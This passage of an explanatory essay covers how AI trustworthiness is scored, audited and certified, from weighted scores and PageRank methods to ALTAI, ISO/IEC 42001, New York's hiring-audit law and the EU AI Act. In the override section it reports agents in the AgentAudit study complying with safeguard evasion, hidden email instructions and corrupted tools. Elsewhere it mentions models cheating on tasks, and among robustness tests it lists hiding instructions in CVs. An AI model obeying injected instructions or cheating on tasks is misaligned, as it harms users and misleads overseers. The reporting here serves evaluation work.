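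Raza and colleagues have not yet validated the framework empirically, which they call an essential next step. Nobody has shown, for example, that systems in safety band 3 cause less harm in use than systems in band 2. The metrics for groups of agents exist only as definitions so far. The framework also has no formula for combining several metrics into one band for a dimension. Safety alone covers toxic language, unsupported claims, refusals and unsafe actions. One assessor could take the lowest of these scores while another could average them, which would again let strong results compensate for weak ones, this time within a dimension.

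### Two systems compared

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to book appointments and compares two products on five of the eight dimensions:

| | Capability | Robustness | Safety | Fairness | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| System B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A is better at the job and B is safer. The combined result depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | Better result |
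|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 2.80 | 2.80 | Tie |
| Mean with 0.4 on capability, 0.15 on each other dimension | 3.10 | 2.60 | A |
| Mean with 0.4 on safety, 0.15 on each other dimension | 2.35 | 2.85 | B |
| Geometric mean | 2.55 | 2.77 | B |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | B |

For example, A's mean with the extra weight on capability is 0.4 × 4 + 0.15 × (3 + 1 + 3 + 3) = 3.10. A is two bands ahead on capability and two behind on safety, and the other bands are equal, so A has the higher mean whenever capability has more weight than safety. A's vendor could make its product win by choosing the weights after seeing the results, so it is important to declare them in advance.

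All these means also treat each step between bands as worth the same, even though bands are only ordered categories, like school grades. For example, an agent drops from 4 to 3 when its unsafe-action rate rises from 4% to 6%, but its band doesn't change when the rate rises from 10% to 19%.

Suppose A's unsafe-action rate is 22%. That gives a safety band of 1 on the ordinary scale, but the override reduces the band to 0 because the rate is above 20%. The minimum and the geometric mean both fall to 0, but the mean with extra weight on capability falls only to 2.95, still above B's 2.60. Because a weighted mean can still favour A after the override, the hospital has to act on the accompanying flag, which marks A as unsuitable for deployment, before it ranks the systems.

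The override also makes the score drop abruptly at a threshold. An agent with an unsafe-action rate of 19% gets a 2, and one with a rate of 20% gets a 0. If an assessor records 100 independent actions and 19 are unsafe, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%, so the assessor cannot tell whether the agent's true rate is below 20%. The hospital would need a much longer test to determine that.

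The "not applicable" rule needs similar care because a vendor might benefit from making a weak dimension hard to measure. If the hospital could not measure A's safety and averaged the other four bands, A's mean would rise from 2.80 to 3.25.

### What an override can miss

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a project for India's IT ministry, tried an override on real models. The researchers gave each agent ten scores from 0 to 100 and combined them in a weighted mean. Security had a weight of only 0.08, so an agent with a 0 for security and full marks for everything else would have scored 92. To prevent this, the researchers capped the total at 30 whenever any of three scores fell below 30. These were security, faithfulness to what the agent's software tools had returned, and "execution integrity", which is roughly whether the agent had followed the expected steps.

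GPT-5 hit this cap on two of the nine tasks. In one, it complied with a user who was trying to get round its safeguards. In the other, which involved an email with hidden instructions, Nag and colleagues classified it as "safe by incompetence", meaning that it avoided the attack only because it did not understand the task. A buyer who saw only the two scores of 30 could not tell these failures apart.

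Some uncapped scores were even more misleading. On a shopping task with a corrupted tool, the Indian model Sarvam 105B scored 74 although the researchers' system classified it as having complied with the attack. Llama 3.3 70B, which the system classified as safe by incompetence, scored 21. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 on the email task although the system classified its behavior as unsafe compliance. Either the cap missed serious failures or some of the classifications were wrong. Both are possible, because each model attempted each task only once and a single AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5 itself, assessed all the results.

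Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average conceals rare disasters. For example, an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm the other 1%. They report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint.

### Choosing weights and making trade-offs

Weights can change which model ranks first in real data too. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) used DecodingTrust's results for eight models that are now obsolete. GPT-4 ranked first when robustness had most of the weight, but Llama 2 ranked first when toxicity had most of it and when all dimensions had equal weight.

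Steinle, of the American research organisation MITRE, proposes trying many sets of weights instead of one. The user states which dimensions matter most and how sure they are. A computer then draws thousands of random sets of weights around those preferences, finds which model scores highest with each set, and recommends the one that wins most often. If the hospital had no preference, A and B would each win about half the time. This would show the hospital that the result depends on the weights, but not whether it should care more about capability or safety. Each score is still a weighted mean, so a model can win despite a serious weakness.

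Another method, Pareto optimality, needs no weights. The assessor rejects a system only if another is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. This rule is hard to object to, but it often leaves several systems to choose from. The assessor would reject neither A nor B, and in Steinle's tests the rule never eliminated more than about half of the models.

Steinle also found that about half of the surviving models never came first under any of 100 million sets of weights, and concluded that Pareto optimality is a poor test of trustworthiness. But the finding may have more to do with weighted means than with Pareto optimality. Suppose three systems score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two dimensions. The third system can never come first, because one of the others always has a weighted mean of at least 5. But a hospital that needs at least 3 on both dimensions would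 have to choose it.

An assessor can also weight a score without noticing. If they average six metrics and four of them concern robustness, robustness gets two-thirds of the weight. Rabanser and colleagues have two metrics for whether an agent takes the same path each time. They average these two before combining them with other metrics, so that path consistency does not count twice. They also suggest leaving both metrics out for creative work, where variety may be welcome.

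Weights reflect the trade-offs a buyer would accept, but engineers have to determine which ones exist. Steinle cites research in which making a model more robust or explainable reduced its fairness. Detailed explanations can also help an attacker reconstruct private data or copy the model, so a bank might explain its fraud detection to customers less fully than a hospital explains a triage ranking to its nurses. An agent that asks for confirmation more often is easier to oversee but slower. A combined score can hide these trade-offs completely. If the dimensions are weighted equally, a system that drops one band in safety and rises one in capability keeps the same mean. Some improvements involve no trade-off, and better training data might raise both accuracy and fairness.

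Assessors may even disagree about whether more of something is good. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for assessing the most powerful models under the EU's code of practice. Users can combine a model's safety score s with its capability c, both out of 100, and set the weight w of capability themselves:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Capability counts against the model in this formula, because a capable model can do more damage if it misbehaves. With w at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 gets an overall score of 80 if its capability is 20, but about 57 if its capability is 60. In Raza and colleagues' framework, by contrast, higher capability earns a better band. Both choices make sense for their purpose, since a hospital wants a competent agent and a regulator may be worried about catastrophes. But the same model could get a high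 "trustworthiness score" from one scheme and a low score from the other.

### Scores from a network of requirements

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, try to make assessment less subjective with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages that Google's founders developed at Stanford University. PageRank treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. The researchers apply it to the ALTAI, the EU expert group's checklist for self-assessment, as follows:

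1. The assessor takes a requirement from the checklist, such as technical robustness and safety, and lists its aspects, such as accuracy and fallback plans.
2. The assessor lists the components of the AI system and draws arrows to show which items rely on which.
3. The algorithm gives every item the same starting score. Each item then passes its score along its outgoing arrows in equal shares.
4. The algorithm repeats this until the scores settle. In each round, an item's new score is typically 85% of what it receives through incoming arrows, plus a small basic allowance that is the same for every item.

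In symbols, the score of item p among N items is

PR(p) = (1 − α)/N + α × sum of PR(q)/L(q) over all items q with an arrow to p

where α is usually 0.85 and L(q) is the number of arrows leaving q. A variant called TrustRank gives the basic allowance only to items that the assessor has marked as trusted. If a component has a high PageRank but a low TrustRank, much of the system relies on it but it has weak links to anything trusted, so Papademas and colleagues recommend monitoring it.

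The worked examples of TrustRank use invented systems. In one, the assessor considers four aspects of robustness and 13 components. If the assessor trusts accuracy and reliability, the fallback plan gets a TrustRank of 0. If the assessor instead trusts the fallback plan and reliability, the fallback plan gets 0.1934, the joint highest score in the network, even though the system is the same. Arrows in the network connect requirements and components, and whichever group they point to tends to score higher.

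The method therefore still depends on subjective choices, but the assessor now makes them when drawing the arrows and choosing the trusted items, not when scoring the fallback plan. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that choosing trusted items is subjective, and they assume that someone has already established which items rely on which. The advantage over an unexplained self-rating is that other people can inspect the network, alter a choice and see how the scores change.

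The more serious problem is that the calculation uses no test results. A component that fails half its tests keeps its score if the arrows and trusted items stay the same. The scores reflect an item's position in a diagram, which might help an assessor decide what to test first but cannot replace the tests.

### Whether to publish a single rating

The main argument for a single rating is that people can use it. A buyer who compares 20 products on eight dimensions has 160 bands to read. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard results that let consumers, companies and governments rank AI systems, partly so that careful developers can profit from their care. It cites LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings. LEED gives partial credit for energy, water, materials and other criteria, so a building can reach one of its four levels without a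 perfect score on any criterion.

A single rating might also help regulators track a system over time. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that monitoring each dimension separately would set off unnecessary alarms, because small changes are common. He would combine the dimensions into a few broad levels, like Euro NCAP's star ratings for cars. A temporary decline in one dimension could be tolerable if the others stayed high, but a lasting decline, or a decline in several dimensions at once, would lead to a new assessment. Developers would have to disclose and justify how they weight the dimensions.

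Opponents reply that the dimensions are not interchangeable. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) bases this argument on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who hold that a good life requires several distinct things and that more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. By analogy, an AI system might express uncertainty clearly and cite its sources well but fail to take one group of users seriously. Its total score could be high even though those users have no good reason to rely on it. A system's strengths and weaknesses also often affect different people. In the booking example, the hospital gains most from A's capability, while its patients bear the risk of unsafe actions.

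This objection to Ferrario's proposal is strong where safety is concerned. If triage software starts to miss more urgent patients, even temporarily, clearer explanations do not help those patients. His tolerance for small changes is more convincing for something like speed.

A single rating also encourages developers to improve whatever is easiest. With equal weights, a price cut that raises efficiency by one band adds as much to the rating as a one-band improvement in safety. Developers can also focus on a metric just below a threshold, since moving from 79% to 80% gains a band but moving from 80% to 99% does not. They can do this with a profile too, but a profile does not let them offset a fall in safety with a price cut.

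Car and building ratings support the case for a single AI rating only if it includes minimum requirements. Euro NCAP publishes separate results for each area of safety and sets a minimum result in every area for each star rating. LEED has prerequisites that a building must meet regardless of how many points it earns. An AI rating could similarly have a minimum band for each dimension, declared weights for ranking the systems that pass, and a published profile for anyone who disagrees with the weights. The hospital would reject A, even without the override, if it required at least a 2 for safety. If it required only a 1, A would pass, and the choice would again depend on the weights.

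## Self-assessment, audits and certificates

The person who assigns the bands for systems A and B may work for the vendor. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that this conflict of interest remains in their framework, because independent evaluators repeat only a small sample of the assessments. A hospital that wants stronger evidence can ask for a certificate, which covers the vendor's procedures, or an outside audit, which covers the product. Both cost more than a self-assessment.

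### ALTAI

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2020) contains questions that developers answer about their own systems. One question under technical robustness is "Did you red-team/pentest the system?", meaning whether people have deliberately attacked it. Another, under societal well-being, is "Could the AI system create the risk of de-skilling of the workforce?", followed by a question about countermeasures if the answer is yes. The triage company could truthfully answer yes to the red-teaming question after a single afternoon of testing.

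The group recommends that the questions be answered by a team that includes developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. Before starting, the team should separately assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination and the rights of children.

An online version turns the answers into a diagram with a score for each of the seven requirements, and adds recommendations. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that users cannot see how much each question counts or how the tool uses their written answers. They also criticise keeping the fundamental-rights assessment separate from the tool, which means a company loses no points for skipping that assessment or doing badly in it.

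Published self-assessments show that a low score may lead to little change. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports a self-assessment of AgeX, which estimates people's ages from dental X-rays. The lowest scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. In response to the first, the developers added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy, but this does not give anyone a new way to correct a wrong estimate. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports an assessment of a factory system that also got lower scores on these two requirements, but the assessment tool generated no recommendations for either.

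A careful team can get more out of the list. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes how eight researchers applied it to a driver-assistance system called SMIRK. Two drafted the answers, two revised them with attention to ethics, and the other four checked them from an industrial perspective. Several people could therefore challenge an answer, although all eight had taken part in SMIRK project workshops. Members of a European project reported in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* that they found the tool reliable and easy to use.

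*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the criticism that ALTAI provides no assessment criterion and leaves the judgement to businesses. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which produced ALTAI, states that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements, and describes the questions as a way to encourage reflection. ALTAI can therefore help a developer notice a neglected risk, but its scores give a buyer only weak evidence that a system is trustworthy.

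### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Fraunhofer's *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* requires a written argument instead of a score. For the fairness of the triage assistant, the steps would be:

1. **Protection requirement.** The assessor rates the damage that unfairness could do as low, medium or high. Decisions about medical treatment count as high. The assessor can skip a dimension rated low, except reliability, which cannot be low. If errors did not matter at all, a random generator could replace the application.
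2. **Risk analysis.** The assessor identifies groups who might be worse off and defines fairness for this use. The objective might be that urgent older patients do not wait longer because of the software.
3. **Criteria.** The developer chooses a metric and a target and justifies both, for example a gap in miss rates of at most two percentage points.
4. **Measures.** The developer records what it has done about the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and the system's operation. Depending on the measure, the evidence is a document, a test report or a description of a process.
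5. **Verdict.** The assessor argues from the measures back to the criteria, first for each area of risk, then for fairness as a whole, and finally across all six dimensions.

The triage assistant's five-point gap would be recorded as a discrepancy, but the assistant would not automatically fail the assessment. A gap can be acceptable if it is within reasonable limits and the developer plausibly shows that a trade-off makes it unavoidable. The triage company would struggle to show this without first trying to retrain the model on more data from older patients.

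Like NIST, Fraunhofer sets no general thresholds, but developers must justify theirs in writing, which gives outsiders something specific to dispute. An assessor can also run new tests instead of relying on the developer's reports, which Fraunhofer says gives a higher level of assurance. An application can pass before anyone uses it, based on planned procedures, so a hospital should later check that the vendor carries them out.

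The catalogue's main drawback is the amount of work it takes to use. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) calls it the most comprehensive guideline of its kind, but cumbersome. For example, a developer has to look through all six dimensions to find every recommended action on data.

### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify combines a questionnaire with software that tests the model. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* breaks each of its eleven principles into desired outcomes, processes for achieving them, and evidence. One outcome under transparency is that users receive the necessary information about a system. The process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy itself.

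These 106 process checks include 17 on safety, 15 on transparency and only one on explainability. According to Data Protection Report, a legal blog, the technical tests cover the principles of fairness, explainability and robustness. The user loads a model file and test data, and the toolkit tests the model as a black box, examining only its inputs and outputs. For applications built on language models, the foundation offers another program, Project Moonshot, which runs benchmarks and red-teaming.

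For the other eight principles, the AI Verify toolkit bases its results on documents. These are quick to check, but a company can have an excellent communication policy and still confuse its customers. Buyers should therefore look at which parts of a report come from tests.

Companies can use AI Verify themselves or hire an outside tester. The AI Verify Foundation accredits testing firms for 12 months at a time, after examining their technical competence, finances, reputation and readiness. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the assessment does not cover later changes or continuing monitoring.

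### Certificates for management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its use or development of AI. It covers leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and continual improvement. An organisation can follow the standard on its own or pay a certification body to audit its compliance.

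Under the usual rules for such certificates, the auditors first read the organisation's documents to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and examine records to check whether people follow the procedures. If the organisation passes, they return for shorter annual checks and repeat the full audit after three years. At the triage company, they might pick five complaints about wrong rankings and trace what happened to each. They would also look for a risk assessment, an assessment of the software's effects on patients, training records and evidence that managers review the results.

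The auditors would check that the company had set a limit for missed urgent patients, tested the assistant and acted on the result. They would not normally repeat the test or decide whether a miss rate of 4% is acceptable. The certificate therefore covers how the company works, and only in the parts named in its scope. Anthropic, for example, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, but that certificate cannot show how often Claude Opus 5.5, a much later model, cheats on a task.

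Certifiers make the same distinction in what they sell. BSI's *AI Foundation Framework* (2026), a brochure from the British standards body, describes five modules on an organisation's management capabilities and two that test how its AI performs in practice.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to certification bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) adds that the market is new and therefore needs specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems*, a notice from the Estonian standards body (EVS, 2025), mentions ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI poses unusual challenges. An auditor experienced in factory inspections, for example, might not think to check whether test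 items had leaked into a model's training data.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments, including laws, standards and benchmarks, and rated each as strong, partial or absent on several criteria. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance and on coverage of a system's life cycle, but found nothing in it on real-world impact. In their view, a system could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's conformity assessment and the NIST framework and still bring its users no measurable benefit. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not replace European legal requirements, for which standards bodies have developed a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286.

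### Audits of a product

To audit a product, an outsider has to examine the system itself and the developer's evidence about it. Raza and colleagues specify an evidence package for this purpose, and for agents they list five items needed to repeat a test: the version of the test environment, the task, the agent's configuration, the settings for generating text and the random seed. An auditor would use such material as follows:

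| Evidence | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Raw scores and confidence intervals | Recalculate the reported results |
| Model and software versions | Check that the developer tested the product it sells |
| Text-generation settings and random seeds | Repeat the test under the same conditions |
| Test items and checks for contamination | Judge whether the model could have memorised the answers |
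| Logs of actions and responses | Find failures that the final score conceals |

Repeating a test from the same materials mainly shows whether the developer reported it correctly. Raza and colleagues propose investigating any repeat whose results fall outside the reported confidence interval. The auditor needs enough new cases to find out whether the result holds more widely. Suppose the triage company reports a miss rate of 4%, and the auditor finds 7 misses among 100 new urgent patients. If the true rate were 4%, chance alone would produce at least 7 misses about 11% of the time, so the finding is only weak evidence against the reported rate. The same miss rate among 1,000 patients, or 70 misses, would be strong evidence against it.

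Auditors often have only black-box access, which lets them send a model questions and read its answers but not inspect its internal workings. They may not know what data the model was trained on, or whether the developer changed the model during the audit. Stephen Casper and other researchers argued in 2024 that such access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because auditors who can see a model's internal workings can devise stronger attacks to test it.

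Developers worry that audits could expose trade secrets and personal data. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wants independent auditors to be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights, but notes that this does not always require making intellectual property public. For example, an auditor could work on the developer's premises and publish only the findings. Readers would then have to trust the auditor more, because they could not check the work themselves.

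Developers may also struggle to explain in plain language how their own tools work, according to *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, which describes an ALTAI session on a hospital tool. An auditor of the triage assistant would need to understand both the code and the emergency department.

A new version can make even a thorough audit out of date. The newer model may behave better, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Gray Swan's cheating test, or worse, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations. A useful audit report therefore names the exact version tested and the changes that would require a new test. An expiry date helps less, because a developer may release several versions before that date.

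### How far assessors agree

There is little direct evidence on whether two assessors would reach the same verdict on an AI system. In a partly comparable exercise, two researchers independently scored each developer for the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index and agreed on 852 of the 1,000 answers. Some of that agreement was due to chance, since two people who each said yes at random 37% of the time, the index's average score, would agree on about 53% of the answers (0.37² + 0.63²). The questions were also relatively easy because they concerned what companies had published. Assessors would probably disagree more about whether a gap between age groups is tolerable.

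AI assessors could disagree as much as the agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Radclyffe and colleagues recommend that AI assessors learn from ESG rating. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ESG ratings of six agencies in a 2022 paper and found an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They attributed 56% of the divergence to agencies measuring the same thing differently and only 6% to different weights. If the same is true of AI assessments, declaring the weights in advance will make assessors more honest but will not bring their results much closer together.

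Good tools do not guarantee that anyone acts on an audit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Victor Ojewale and others, who interviewed 35 practitioners and analysed 435 auditing tools. Ojewale's team found that many of the tools helped with setting standards or evaluation, but fell short of what is needed to hold anyone accountable for an audit's findings.

### New York City's hiring law

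New York City has tried to make audits compulsory. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, as well as for combinations of them:

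impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audit doesn't have to show that the tool selects good employees.

In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell an employer with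 no such tool from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. They reported that unclear definitions, including the definition of an independent auditor, had hampered the law, and that auditors had trouble getting data. A vendor may hold the tool's scores while the employers who use it hold the applicants' details, so an auditor may need several companies to cooperate to calculate one ratio.

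Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The vague definitions may explain part of that gap, but the result of a review can also depend heavily on who carries it out.

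### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that the market gives developers too little reason to be careful. They compare AI to the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and so won't pay extra for any. An AI developer who pays for safety staff and thorough tests has the same problem if a careless competitor can make identical claims. Publishing more information doesn't solve it, because a company that documents its product's weaknesses helps its rivals and anyone who wants to sue it.

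Of the 56 people in venture capital who answered a 2026 survey, 73% thought that companies with a more responsible approach to AI were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and records opinions, so it is better evidence that investors find AI risks hard to judge than that careful companies earn more.

The proposed remedy is tiered certification by independent bodies. Certifiers would examine the whole system in use, including the staff and procedures around it, and would keep monitoring it. For the higher tiers, a developer would also have to show benefits. The triage company, for example, might have to show that urgent patients see a doctor sooner when nurses use the assistant.

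One objection is that organisations lack the measurement infrastructure for this. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading AI developers already produce safety evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. The lowest tier would rely on such evidence, and the requirements would rise as methods improved. This is a good answer for large developers at the lowest tier, but it is less convincing for the higher tiers, because they also say that no mature, widely adopted set of metrics for benefits exists. A small company selling triage software may lack the records even for the lowest tier.

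The other objection is that law is more legitimate than a private certificate, since legislators have democratic authority and courts can enforce the laws they pass. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that law has these advantages, but say that it moves too slowly for AI. They see certification as a complement to law, with laws setting the minimum, standards translating it into technical requirements and certifiers checking the results. As evidence of political interest, they point to a Connecticut law of June 2026 that creates a pilot programme for independent verification organisations. The Connecticut law shows that legislation and certification can work together, but it also supports the objection, since the state defines the objectives that those organisations will check.

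A third difficulty is that buyers may ignore the certificate and choose by price or brand. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore want procurement rules, insurers and investors to take certification into account. They cite as a precedent SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing how service companies protect customers' data. It became effectively compulsory for many suppliers once large customers began to demand it. A few large hospital groups could put similar pressure on makers of triage software.

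### When the assessed company pays

Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the AI industry could capture the certifiers. They call for public-interest governance, disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, and regular checks that different certifiers apply the same standards. These safeguards are particularly important when the applicant chooses and pays the certifier, as usually happens with ISO certificates. An auditor who fails a client may lose next year's fee, and a company can look for a more lenient auditor. New York's law excludes auditors who helped to develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the company being audited can still choose and pay the auditor.

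Commercial ties can also be less direct. The AI Verify Foundation, which tries to match AI companies with testers, notes that a tester may use the arrangement to win paid work, particularly after testing a product for free. The foundation's leading members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, which all sell AI. BSI promises to guide clients through its modules and also awards the mark at the end. The general certification rules prohibit a certifier from consulting on a management system that it certifies, although it may offer general training. These ties give a buyer reason to ask who paid for an assessment and what else the assessor sells, though they do not show that a particular result is wrong.

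The best evidence on how payment affects auditors' accuracy comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

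The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. AI audits also require more judgement than measuring smoke from a chimney, so biased results are harder to detect by repeating the tests. Still, a regulator or a group of hospitals could copy the main features by collecting fees from vendors, assigning auditors at random and repeating a sample of their tests. The auditors would have to understand emergency medicine, and there may at first be too few qualified people for the choice to be very random.

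## How European law makes standards a route to compliance

Under the EU AI Act, most companies that sell high-risk AI systems may assess the systems themselves, but they are legally responsible for the result. They must meet the Act's requirements, keep the evidence and sign a declaration that the system complies. Most breaches can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

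The Act's requirements are general. For example, a system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy for its purpose. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985, with legislators setting essential requirements and standards bodies working out the technical details. A company that follows the resulting harmonised standards is presumed to comply. Most of the AI standards are late. Partly for this reason, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

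### Which systems are high-risk

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Annex III of the Act lists employment as one of eight areas of high-risk use, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The company is the provider of this CV-screening tool, and an employer who uses it is the deployer.

A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs to a common layout might qualify. Its provider would still have to document the reasons and register the software in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments shortened the registration form. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating aspects of a person. A tool that ranks job candidates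 by their predicted performance does this, so it remains high-risk.

The other high-risk group is AI in products that already need an outside assessment under EU law, such as lifts and medical devices. The AI must be the product itself or a "safety component" of it. The amendments narrowed this term to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

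### What the provider has to do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system, and Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system.

| Article | Subject | Possible step for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Work out how the tool could reject qualified people, and test for it |
| 10 | Data and data governance | Check whether the past hiring decisions in the training data favoured men |
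| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the design, data and test results for inspectors |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Log every ranking automatically |
| 13 | Transparency towards deployers | Tell employers how accurate the tool is and where it does worse |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, ignore or reverse a ranking |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reword CVs, or hide instructions in them, and see whether the ranking changes |
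| 17 | Quality management | Name the people who approve releases and handle complaints |

Article 9 is stricter than the NIST framework in requiring the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, so the provider cannot choose a limit after seeing the results. The CV tool's provider might decide that the rejection rate for qualified women may be at most 3 percentage points higher than the rate for qualified men. If the tool rejects 12% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men, the 4-point gap exceeds the limit, and the provider has to correct the tool before selling it.

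The Act does not set the 3-point limit, so a less careful provider could choose 10. That provider would have to convince the authorities that a 10-point limit suits the tool's purpose and that the remaining risk is acceptable. An employer using the tool could also face a claim under discrimination law, which applies separately.

To compare groups, the provider may need data that EU privacy law protects strictly, such as candidates' ethnic origin. A new Article 4a allows the provider to use such data if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to deployers, so an employer could run its own check but is not required to.

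### From a request to a presumption

A harmonised standard gains its legal effect in five steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standard. National bodies appoint its experts, and outsiders can comment on the draft during a public enquiry.
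3. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and with its own request.
4. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses cover which legal requirements.
5. A provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity with those requirements.

The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the standards that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose inspectors doubt that the CV tool is robust. If the provider followed a cited standard on robustness, the inspectors would have to show that the tool still falls short of the law. If the provider used its own method, it would have to persuade them that the method was good enough. The Commission slightly overstated the effect when it told the European Ombudsman,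 who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant", because authorities can still disprove conformity.

In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission limits the presumption of conformity to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". Following a cybersecurity standard therefore gives a provider no presumption that it meets requirements on bias.

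Standards are voluntary, so a provider can instead rely on its own methods, an international standard or a draft. If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any, but might publish guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help the CV tool's provider understand the law, but would not shift the burden of proof.

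### The standards and their status

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21 has grouped some of these together. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
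| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, part 1 | Draft |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229, part 2 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |

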